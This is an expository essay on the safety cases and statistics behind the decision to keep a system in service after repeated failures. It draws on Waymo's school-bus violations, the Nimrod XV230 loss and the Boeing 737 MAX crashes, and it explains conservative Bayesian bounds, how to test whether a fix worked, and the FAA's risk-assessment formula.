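# Keeping an AI system in operation after repeated failures: recurring incidents and cumulative risk in safety cases

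## Safety cases, incidents and what a repeat reveals

When an AI system in public service fails several times in the same way, its operator and regulator must decide whether it may keep running. The decision is difficult because the system works well most of the time, the failures may have hurt nobody, and the operator may already have installed a fix that it believes in.

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to decide whether to pause service after repeated failures. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to stop driving at the hours when children get on and off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eleven days later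 the company announced a recall, in this case a formal notice to the regulator about a software update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service as the district had asked.

### The parts of a safety case

The reasoning behind a decision to keep a system in operation after repeated failures belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines the term in nearly these words, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition for autonomous systems generally. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*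 (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and a rationale (which most engineers call the argument) that explains why the evidence supports the claims.

A safety case for a robotaxi might include the narrow claim that the car stays stopped while a school bus is loading children. The argument might be that the software recognises a bus's flashing lights and extended stop arm, that it holds the car still until the lights are off and the arm is folded back, and that the tests covered the streets and light conditions in which the car will meet buses. The evidence would be simulated encounters, runs on a closed track and logs from the road. This claim would support a broader one, and in Wagner and Carlan's template the top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain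 (ODD), the set of places, roads, weather and times for which its makers designed it.

Arguments of this kind are usually inductive. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, so a safety case that was reasonable when it was approved can turn out to rest on a false premise. Incidents are the most common way to discover this. An incident is an event in which the system behaved unsafely, whether or not anyone was harmed, and a near miss is an incident that almost caused harm. To interpret the number of incidents, an assessor also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which the failure could have occurred. For the school bus claim, exposure is the number of loading buses that the cars meet, so a million miles driven at night adds almost nothing to it.

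After an incident, engineers look for the root cause, the fault that produced the behaviour. Waymo gave one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release of 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The remedy, the change intended to remove the defect, was an update that stops the car from prioritising clearing the way over staying still.

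Besides repairing the system, an operator can shrink its operational design domain (ODD). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that Waymo had treated stopped school buses as inside its ODD while handling them incorrectly, and should have moved them outside it until it had a proven fix. That would have been a partial stand-down, a decision to stop operating in some conditions until the operator shows that the problem is solved. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo took such a step over a different problem in 2026, restricting freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes.

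### Separate files or one pattern

Organisations handle incidents in two broad ways. In individual handling, engineers investigate an event, find its cause, install a fix and close the file. In pattern handling, they group events by hazard, the potential source of harm, and compare the number of events in each group with the number predicted in the safety case.

Handling incidents individually is necessary, since nobody can write a remedy without a root cause. But engineers can resolve each incident competently while the number of incidents keeps growing. The standard example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts the findings of the official review he led. Fuel leaks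 in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, and the safety case, contracted out to the manufacturers in 2004–05, had missed the fatal risk. Human Factors 101's summary of the review, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, describes earlier incidents that the Ministry of Defence treated as one-offs. After a serious incident to another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

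The failure of the Nimrod safety case can be judged without hindsight. It was written to argue that the aircraft was safe, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, who knew about the leaks, had no part in writing it. Haddon-Cave recommended calling it a "risk case" instead, to keep attention on the hazards that remain. The warnings in the maintenance records are weaker evidence, because an inquiry that starts from a crash will always find warnings, and 30 years of records contain many after which no accident followed.

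To handle a pattern of incidents, an operator needs a prediction to compare it with. Without one, the operator cannot tell whether a fifth incident is surprising. Wagner and Carlan get their prediction from a fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine to produce a hazard, with an expected frequency for each cause. If the frequencies on the road differ from those in testing, the operator has an issue to resolve. If the difference contradicts a claim in the safety case, the operator may even ground the fleet while engineers diagnose it. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, develop a similar link for aircraft that taxi autonomously, using measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment underlying the safety case.

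Grouping incidents can also become an excuse to wait for more of them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, reject the traditional recall approach, in which a manufacturer waits for an unambiguous trend in accidents before acting. They argue that self-driving technology is so new that its makers should respond to every incident, including near misses. On that view, investigators should examine each incident individually and compare it with the others before closing the file.

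### Three readings of a recurrence

A recurrence is another incident of the same hazardous kind, whether or not it has the same technical cause. Most simply, it can show that the failure rate is higher than the operator claimed. This weakens the claim about that hazard, and the top claim to the extent that it relies on the hazard claim. It does not by itself weaken claims about other hazards, since a car that mishandles school buses may handle red lights as well as ever. One repeat can be bad luck, and the number needed to refute a claimed rate depends on the exposure.

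When a failure recurs after a fix, it also casts doubt on the organisation's claim that it can find faults and tell when it has removed them. The operator has searched for the cause, changed the software, tested the change and declared the problem solved, and at least one of those steps has gone wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes validation of the correction a condition for returning a system to service, and a repeat is evidence that the validation was too weak for that purpose. Many other safety claims rely on the same engineers and tests, so they lose support as well. Koopman drew this conclusion about Waymo after what he counted as two failed fixes, and called the result a collapse of the company's safety argument. That is too strong if a fix reduced the number of violations without ending them, as Waymo maintained when it reported "material improvement". A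 partial fix still disproves the claim that the problem is solved, but it leaves open how far to distrust the tests on everything else.

Recurrence can also expose monitoring that missed earlier events. This undermines the claim that the operator would know if its cars were misbehaving, and every reassuring count in the safety case depends on that claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several reasons why a clean record may mean little, including limited use, incomplete reporting and chance. In Austin, cameras mounted on the school buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026). Koopman infers that violations go unseen in cities without such cameras. The inference is plausible, but according to Waymo's recall report, the company's own field monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September 2025, without a police citation. The report mentions "increased rates"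 of such events in October but gives no figure.

Which reading applies depends partly on when the behaviour behind the school bus incidents began. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the cars had always behaved this way, Waymo either failed to notice or failed to act. If the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, Waymo's release testing let a dangerous change through, and the millions of miles driven on earlier software were poor evidence about the current version. Waymo traces the behaviour to its August release, which fits the second case and would mean that its monitoring in earlier years did not miss the problem.

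### What counts as the same failure

All of this depends on counting repeated failures, which requires deciding what makes two failures the same. Two events can count as the same failure because they share a cause, because the vehicle behaved the same way in both, or because they created the same hazard.

Whether an incident on 12 January 2026 counts as a repeat depends on whether incidents are grouped by cause, behaviour or hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a loading school bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. On the preliminary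 facts, the immediate trigger was a person's wrong answer, so someone counting by cause would not group this incident with those that the August software change produced. Someone counting by behaviour would, because the car again stopped and then went too early. Someone counting by hazard would also include it, along with the cars that, according to Koopman, never visibly slowed.

The published totals differ accordingly. In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations related to the behaviour it had diagnosed. The Austin district counted every illegal pass and had 19 by late November and 23 by late January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds six from schools in Atlanta. Classification explains only part of the gap, because Waymo's count ends on 14 November and a citation is a different unit from a violation on video.

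Whether recurrences are counted by cause or by hazard matters most when judging if a remedy worked. Suppose the November update removed the fault it targeted. The remedy succeeded if recurrences are counted by cause, since there were none, but it failed if they are counted by hazard, because cars kept passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. NHTSA describes the defect by the cars' behavior, passing a bus after first slowing or stopping, and says it has yet to determine what caused the later incidents.

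That order is sensible because a school district or a regulator can see a car pass a bus, while the cause usually comes from the operator's own investigation. If the operator may define each new cause as a new problem, it never has to record a repeat. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that NHTSA has long treated as a defect any behaviour or design flaw that it can associate with a pattern of losses, at times without a specific technical fault. But a class can be too wide. If the hazard were "endangers a pedestrian", almost any two incidents would match and no remedy could ever pass. Assessors can use the claims in the safety case to decide how wide the class should be. A claim about school buses calls for a count of school bus incidents, and a claim that an update removed a particular fault calls for a count by cause. Assessors should define the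 class before they count, because afterwards each party will know which definition suits it.

### Safe on average, safe at a school bus

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This can be true without affecting the school bus claim. Loading buses make up a tiny share of what a robotaxi encounters, so a car could mishandle every one of them and its average would barely change.

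Safety on average and safety in one situation are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Koopman's test for the second claim is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical case in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject that trade-off even though it saves lives overall. Manufacturers using ISO 26262, the general standard for faults in vehicle electronics, in practice assess hazards one at a time, while under UL 4600 acceptability depends on the overall risk. Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA has not historically excused a defect because the vehicle was safer overall.

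The average does matter when deciding whether to ground the whole fleet. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, grounding every car sends passengers back to the more dangerous option, and some will be hurt who would not have been. This is a serious objection to grounding the fleet, but a much weaker one to keeping cars away from school buses for a few hours a day, which preserves nearly all of the benefit. Wagner and Carlan mention routes that avoid school zones as an ordinary example of an operational control.

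A claim about one situation also needs a fair comparison for that situation, which is hard to find. Koopman divided 24 violations by Waymo's Austin fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, and put the equivalent for the city's human drivers at roughly 1 per cent. But a robotaxi works for much of the day and probably meets far more school buses than a private car, so a ratio per vehicle overstates the difference by an unknown amount. A fairer comparison would use violations per loading bus encountered, for robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets.

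## The arithmetic of repeated failures and of fixes

The number of violations per loading bus encountered is a failure rate, and such failures are usually modelled as a Poisson process. In this model, failures occur independently and every unit of exposure carries the same small chance of one. If the rate is λ failures per encounter and the cars meet t loading buses, the expected number of failures is λt and the chance of none is exp(−λt).

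Nobody observes λ directly. An assessor has a count, and has to ask how large the expected number could have been before so low a count became implausible. With an expected number of 3.0, the chance of a clean record is exp(−3.0), or 5 per cent, so 3.0 is the 95 per cent upper bound after no failures. The exact limits in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* rise to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Dividing them by the exposure gives a bound on the rate. For a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, the consequences are these:

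| Failures seen | Upper bound on expected count | Upper bound on rate after 30,000 encounters | Encounters needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 78,000 |

A record can fail to support a claim without refuting it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, three failures are expected in 30,000 encounters. By the lower limits in the same source, it takes seven failures to contradict the claim with 95 per cent confidence. One to six failures neither support the claim nor refute it, so the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. In a safety case that is the operator, who therefore can no longer rely on this claim after the first failure.

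Unlike these bounds, Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor knew beforehand. It starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the data. In the standard version, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t) after k failures in exposure t, with mean (a + k)/(b + t). The prior works like earlier data, with a as the number of failures and b as the number of encounters. The update is easy to compute, but a and b are hard to justify, and the result depends heavily on them when failures are few.

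### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires less input from the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to autonomous vehicles using three numbers. The engineering goal ε is the failure rate the developers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that they achieved it. The third number is a floor, the lowest failure rate any current vehicle could have, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing θ by looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults.

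Infinitely many prior beliefs fit these three numbers. CBI uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim, which here is that the failure rate is below some bound p. Failure rates can be good (up to ε), middling (between ε and p) or bad (above p). Zhao and colleagues prove that a single rate can represent each region without changing the worst-case confidence. Probability on a middling rate would raise confidence in the claim, so the worst prior puts none there, leaving probability θ on one good rate and 1 − θ on one bad rate. These are the good rate that makes the observed record least likely and the bad rate that makes it most likely.

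After n miles without a failure, the least favourable good rate is ε itself and the least favourable bad rate lies just above p. The confidence that the assessor can guarantee is then, very nearly,

θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)].

Clean miles shrink the term with p faster than the terms with ε, so the confidence climbs towards 1.

CBI began in fields such as nuclear protection, where assessors dealt only with test records without failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records with failures, because autonomous vehicles do crash. Unless the record is extremely long, a failure changes the least favourable good rate to the floor, the lowest rate that technology allows. A car that good would almost never have failed, so the failure counts heavily against this car being good. If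 the observed rate k/n is higher than p, the least favourable bad rate also changes, to k/n.

Zhao and colleagues compared CBI with the classical statistics in *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death, which is the bound of 3.0 divided by the human rate. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that initial confidence is 10 per cent.

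Once people have died, CBI becomes much stricter than the other methods. Zhao and colleagues take a record with 43 deaths and a claim of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, 20 per cent better than human drivers. To support that claim, the RAND method requires 5.0 billion miles, ordinary Bayesian inference with a uniform prior 6.4 billion, and CBI 79 billion. But the RAND method sets an easier test. The upper bound for 43 deaths in 5.0 billion miles is about 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the human rate, so such a record would not establish 0.87. The fair comparison is therefore between 6.4 and 79 billion. With one death and a claim of 0.41 per 100 million miles, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles and CBI 3.9 billion.

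The formula also shows how much a single death adds to the mileage an operator needs. If 69 million miles without a death have shown the cars to be no worse than people, and then someone dies, the operator needs about 1.56 billion miles in total to make the same claim, over twenty times as many. Under the classical bounds, the total rises only from 275 million to 435 million. Much of the increase under CBI comes from the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. A floor of one in 10<sup>11</sup> would cut the total to about 710 million. An assessor who wants to use CBI after a failure therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the goal.

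The same logic can make lost confidence impossible to regain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that fails once after a long clean record, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, a finite number of clean runs restores the lost confidence. But no number of clean runs is enough if the assessor knows which type of failure it was and cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail that way. Knowing less about the failure therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion. An operator that reports only its total number of failures, without separating cars that stopped and then went from cars that never slowed, may be making its record look better in the same way.

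CBI's reduction from 275 to 69 million miles, which applies before any failure, comes entirely from 90 per cent confidence that the cars are already a hundred times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues think a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, verified by conventional methods, could help to justify this confidence, but they concede that supporting such strong beliefs still needs research. The subsystem probably would not help much at a school bus, where the car may misjudge whether it is allowed to go even though its equipment is working perfectly.

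### Testing whether a fix worked

In an invented example, a fleet of robotaxis illegally passes loading school buses 14 times in 20,000 encounters. The operator installs a software fix, and the cars do it 5 times in the next 10,000 encounters. The rate has fallen from 7 to 5 per 10,000, so the operator could truthfully report a 29 per cent reduction.

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) sets out a test for such comparisons that does not require knowing the underlying rate. A third of the encounters fell in the later period, so if the fix did nothing, each of the 19 failures had a one in three chance of falling there too. The number of failures in that period then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or fewer, a result at least as good as the one observed, is 35 per cent.

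The data are equally poor evidence that the fix failed, because they are compatible with anything from a four-fifths reduction in the failure rate to a doubling of it. The improvement would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the fleet had had no more than one failure in the later period. Even a fix that truly halved the rate would produce that result only about 14 per cent of the time. Neither the lower rate nor the lack of a significant improvement should therefore count as proof of whether the fix worked.

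The number of failure-free encounters the operator needs depends on the improvement it claims. About 4,300 would show that the rate is below the old 7 per 10,000. Showing a tenfold reduction, to 0.7 per 10,000, would take about 43,000 (3.0 divided by that rate), more than twice the exposure before the fix. A single failure during that period would raise the requirement to 68,000 encounters. These figures treat the old rate as exactly 7 per 10,000, although it comes from only 14 events. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the 43,000 to about 48,000.

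Collecting this evidence on public roads could endanger children. If the fix did nothing, 43,000 encounters would produce about 30 more violations. The operator would not have to wait for all of them, since the first would probably come within a couple of thousand encounters. But finding out this way would still mean at least one more car passing a bus while children board, which is a reason to test the fix on a track first.

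CBI can reduce the requirement if the assessor has good reason to trust the fix. With 90 per cent confidence that the fix reduced the rate a hundredfold, about 12,000 clean encounters support the tenfold claim. The operator's history of fixes is an obvious source of that confidence. A Beta(9, 1) distribution describes an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a fix will work, as though nine of ten earlier fixes had worked. After one failed fix, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 82 per cent, and after two it becomes Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 75 per cent. At 75 per cent confidence, CBI requires about 29,000 clean encounters for the third fix instead of 12,000.

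The less experience trust is based on, the further it falls after a failure. If an assessor's initial 90 per cent was little more than an impression, modelled as Beta(0.9, 0.1), it would drop to 30 per cent after two failures, and CBI would then require about 60,000 encounters, more than the classical bound does. The calculation also treats all fixes as alike. A fault that remains after two attempted fixes is probably harder to fix than average, though the engineers also know more about it by then. Finally, the calculation counts every fix as either a success or a failure, so the operator and the regulator have to agree beforehand how to count a partial improvement.

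### From failures to harm

A violation rate is not yet a risk to children. For that the assessor needs the chance h that a failure hurts someone, and the length of operation. If harmful failures also follow a Poisson process, the chance of at least one over an exposure t is

1 − exp(−λ × t × h).

Suppose the invented fleet still fails in 5 of every 10,000 encounters, meets 20,000 loading buses a year, and injures a child in 1 per cent of its failures. The expected number of injuries is then 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 9.5 per cent. If the fleet grows tenfold with the same software and failure rate, the expected number rises to 1 a year and the chance to 63 per cent, although no individual car has become worse.

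A constant failure rate therefore doesn't justify keeping a growing fleet in service. To hold the yearly risk steady, the operator has to reduce the rate as fast as exposure grows. If a fix halves the rate while the fleet quadruples, the yearly risk still doubles. Risk also accumulates over time, which is why aviation authorities limit how long an aircraft may fly with a known defect.

Uncertainty about the rate makes these predictions uncertain too. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case chance that software will get through its next m uses without failing, given its past successes and failures. For the assessor who was 90 per cent confident of a hundredfold reduction and has since seen 12,000 clean encounters, the formula guarantees a chance of about 90 per cent that the next 12,000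 will also be clean, but only about 40 per cent for the next 120,000. The worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for a bound on the rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other produces errors that are always optimistic.

The chance of harm per failure, h, is often the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose a fleet has had 25 incidents, all harmless. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, written about adverse events in medicine, recommends the exact binomial distribution for such cases, because the usual approximations fail when the count is zero. If h were 11.3 per cent, a run of 25 harmless incidents would still occur 5 per cent of the time, so the record only shows that h is below about 11 per cent. With ten failures a year, an h of 11 per cent means a 68 per cent chance of an injury within the year, compared with 9.5 per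 cent if h is 1 per cent.

Showing that h is below 1 per cent would take about 300 harmless incidents, and no regulator should want to wait for that many. A better estimate has to come from details that are available from the first incident onwards, such as how fast the car was moving, how near the children were, and whether the car would have stopped for a child who stepped out.

### Evidence from before a change

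A fix may also make the earlier record weaker evidence about the current system. Strictly, an update creates a new system, and Salako and Muhammad state in their 2026 paper that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. On that view, the count of encounters restarts with each update, and an operator that updates its cars every few weeks may never accumulate 43,000 encounters on one version.

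Operators prefer to keep counting the miles driven before a fix but drop the earlier failures, on the grounds that the fix has dealt with them. Dropping the failures requires evidence that the fix removed their cause, and operators also need evidence that it broke nothing else before they can keep counting the failure-free miles. An update can easily break something else, as Waymo says its August 2025 release did.

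Zhao and colleagues quantify the second requirement. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If φ is 100 per cent, the same claim holds for the new version without any testing. At 99 per cent, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, far more than the old version needed with no prior evidence.

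This looks paradoxical, since 80 per cent confidence ought to be better than none. It happens because the assessor had a direct belief that the old version met its engineering goal, but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old. An extremely long clean record can even make matters worse, because the worst case is then that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also include a direct belief about the new situation. Their example is a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent, which they take to justify 90 per cent confidence that the new season is no worse. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old season then replace about 120 from the new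 one. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season, adding a thousand old ones raises the guaranteed confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, but the benefit levels off as old evidence accumulates.

An exchange rate of roughly eight to one means that lifetime mileage is weaker evidence than operators who quote it suggest, but still too useful to discard, as some critics would. The rate depends on the example's assumptions that the record contains no failures and the car's software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to future work. The example therefore doesn't cover a system after a failed fix, when the old record contains failures and the software has changed. Evidence carries over best when the system is the same, the new conditions can be shown to be easier and the old record has no failures.

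### Conditions that an average conceals

The invented fleet can also show how a useless fix can appear to work. Suppose the cars fail at 12 loading buses per 10,000 in darkness and at 2 per 10,000 in daylight. Before the fix, half of the 20,000 encounters were in the dark, so we would expect 12 failures in darkness and 2 in daylight, or 7 per 10,000 encounters overall. After the fix, the mornings are lighter and only 3,000 of the 10,000 encounters are in the dark. Even if the cars haven't changed, we would expect 3.6 failures in darkness and 1.4 in daylight, or 5 per 10,000 overall. The drop from 7 to 5 is due entirely to the season.

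Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, offers a method that divides the operational design domain into operating conditions. The method maintains separate beliefs about the share of its miles a car drives in each condition and the accident rate in that condition. It updates the shares from the miles driven, whether or not anything went wrong, and the rates from the miles and accidents recorded in each condition. It then weights the accident rates by these shares to get the overall risk.

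The two sets of beliefs can be based on different data. A single car provides little data on rare accidents, so the rates come from the whole fleet. The mix comes from the car's own driving, because the fleet's average mix may not describe any actual car.

In one of Popov's examples, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. One of them drives 45 of those miles in the most dangerous of five conditions, which the assessor had expected to make up a tenth of its driving. Judged on its own data, that car's expected accident rate rises by about 30 per cent, because its greater exposure to the dangerous condition raises the estimate more than the accident-free miles lower it. The fleet average hides this increase. An operator deciding on a partial stand-down therefore needs the data for individual cars to identify which cars or conditions to withdraw.

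Popov considers the method better than any that uses a single overall rate, including CBI, which sometimes gave the more optimistic answer in his earlier comparison. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI is guaranteed to be conservative only relative to the evidence and model the assessor supplies, and that it would have been conservative in that comparison if it had included the operating conditions. Both sides agree that an assessor who leaves out known conditions can get a dangerously optimistic result from a method that seems cautious.

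Separating accident rates by condition requires a lot of detailed data. Popov used contrived numbers because he found no accident database in the US, Britain or Germany with enough detail to try the method on. Splitting 19 failures among five conditions leaves about four in each, so the bounds within a condition are much wider than the bound on the average. The method also assumes that cars correctly recognise which condition they are in, and that accident rates in different conditions are independent, although a single software fault could raise several of them at once.

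### Clusters, drift and unknown exposure

All these calculations, apart from the separation by condition, assume that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, but real failures cluster. For example, one badly placed bus stop on a popular route can cause several violations in a week and none after the roadworks end. If failures in the invented fleet came in groups of three on average, 43,000 clean encounters would bound the rate of groups at 0.7 per 10,000 encounters, and therefore the rate of failures at 2.1 per 10,000. The operator would have shown about a threefold reduction, not the tenfold reduction it believed it had shown.

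Salako and Muhammad examined the case where an assessor has some doubt that successive outcomes are independent. The guaranteed confidence rises at first with the number of clean runs, but eventually falls and approaches zero. This is because a very long series of clean runs may mean only that conditions stayed easy, in a system that would fail if they changed. The simple model, which assumes independence, remains a good guide for longer when the doubt is smaller.

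Failure rates also change over time, and a downward trend does not establish that the latest version is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models, which extrapolate from past improvements in software, to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, the occasions when a test car hands control to its human driver. They recommend the models for planning tests but reject them for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because a trend across many updates does not show that every update was an improvement. If the newest update made things worse, the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. A fix can also seem more effective than it is, because operators tend to install fixes after an unusually bad run, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not the fix works.

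The most common obstacle is that nobody knows the exposure. The Austin totals, for example, include violations but not the occasions on which a car waited correctly. In the invented example, the rate fell because the 5 later failures came from 10,000 encounters. If part of that period was a school holiday and the true number was nearer 7,000, the rate after the fix was about 7 per 10,000, the same as before. An operator can log every loading bus that its cars detect, but the log will omit any bus that the software failed to recognise, and those encounters are the most likely to end in a violation. When the exposure is uncertain, the cautious course is to use the lowest figure the operator can document, because a smaller exposure gives a higher rate for the same number of failures.

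## Boeing 737 MAX: the decision to keep flying after the first crash

Exposure is easier to establish in aviation because airlines log every flight, so regulators can calculate the risk of leaving an aircraft in service with a known fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this for the Boeing 737 MAX in December 2018, five weeks after one had crashed. It let the type keep flying, and another crashed three months later.

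The software involved in both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional flight-control software, not AI. The case is included with the AI cases because the regulator made a numerical estimate of the risk of continued operation after the first crash, and the second crash soon provided a test of that estimate.

### From the first crash to the grounding

MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how the pilots tried to counter MCAS as it activated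 more than 20 times. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which requires operators to take specified actions to restore an aircraft to an acceptable level of safety. A hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) quotes the directive's warning of "possible impact with terrain". The FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, but the software was not changed.

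The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval. The FAA later told Congress that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that the failure looked quite different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so the instructions made it slower to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive. On 27 November it told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

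FAA engineers prepared their risk calculation on 3 December, and a review board considered it on 11 December. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019 the FAA was still describing the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after Boeing showed the agency that the paths of the two crashed flights matched and that the wing flaps were up, the setting in which MCAS operates.

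### How the FAA calculates the risk

The FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In 2018 its engineers worked from the 2011 edition of the handbook. A draft successor, which the FAA opened for comment in March 2025 according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), gives the basic formula as

expected deaths = (F × U × Σ × T) × CP × (FIR × EO).

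F is the frequency of the failure per flight hour, U the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ the number of aircraft and T the number of days. Their product is the expected number of failures. CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that a failure leads to a crash. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the fraction of people on board who die, and EO is the number of people on board. When every aircraft has the same design flaw, as with MCAS, engineers use the frequency of the event that triggers the flaw as F. For the MAX, that event was a sensor failing and giving too high a reading.

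The formula gives the fleet risk, which is the total number of deaths to expect. The risk to an individual traveller, the chance of being killed per flight hour, is F × CP × FIR. The FAA needs both because fleet risk can be low in a small fleet even when each passenger faces serious danger, and high in a large fleet even when each flight is fairly safe.

Engineers make the calculation once for the aircraft's remaining life, as if nobody corrected the defect, and again for the period until the fix is installed. The second period includes the time to design the fix, write the directive, supply parts and do the work. The draft FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* has separate guidelines for each:

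| Decision | Fleet risk | Risk to an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Is the defect a safety issue? | 3 deaths over the remaining life | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Is the risk acceptable until the fix? | 3 deaths, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Above 1 in a million, consider urgent action; above 1 in 100,000, no passenger flights |

These guidelines apply to airliners with at least 150 people on board, and the review board may depart from them. Engineers can also set the expected deaths equal to the guideline and solve for T to find how many days are available for the fix.

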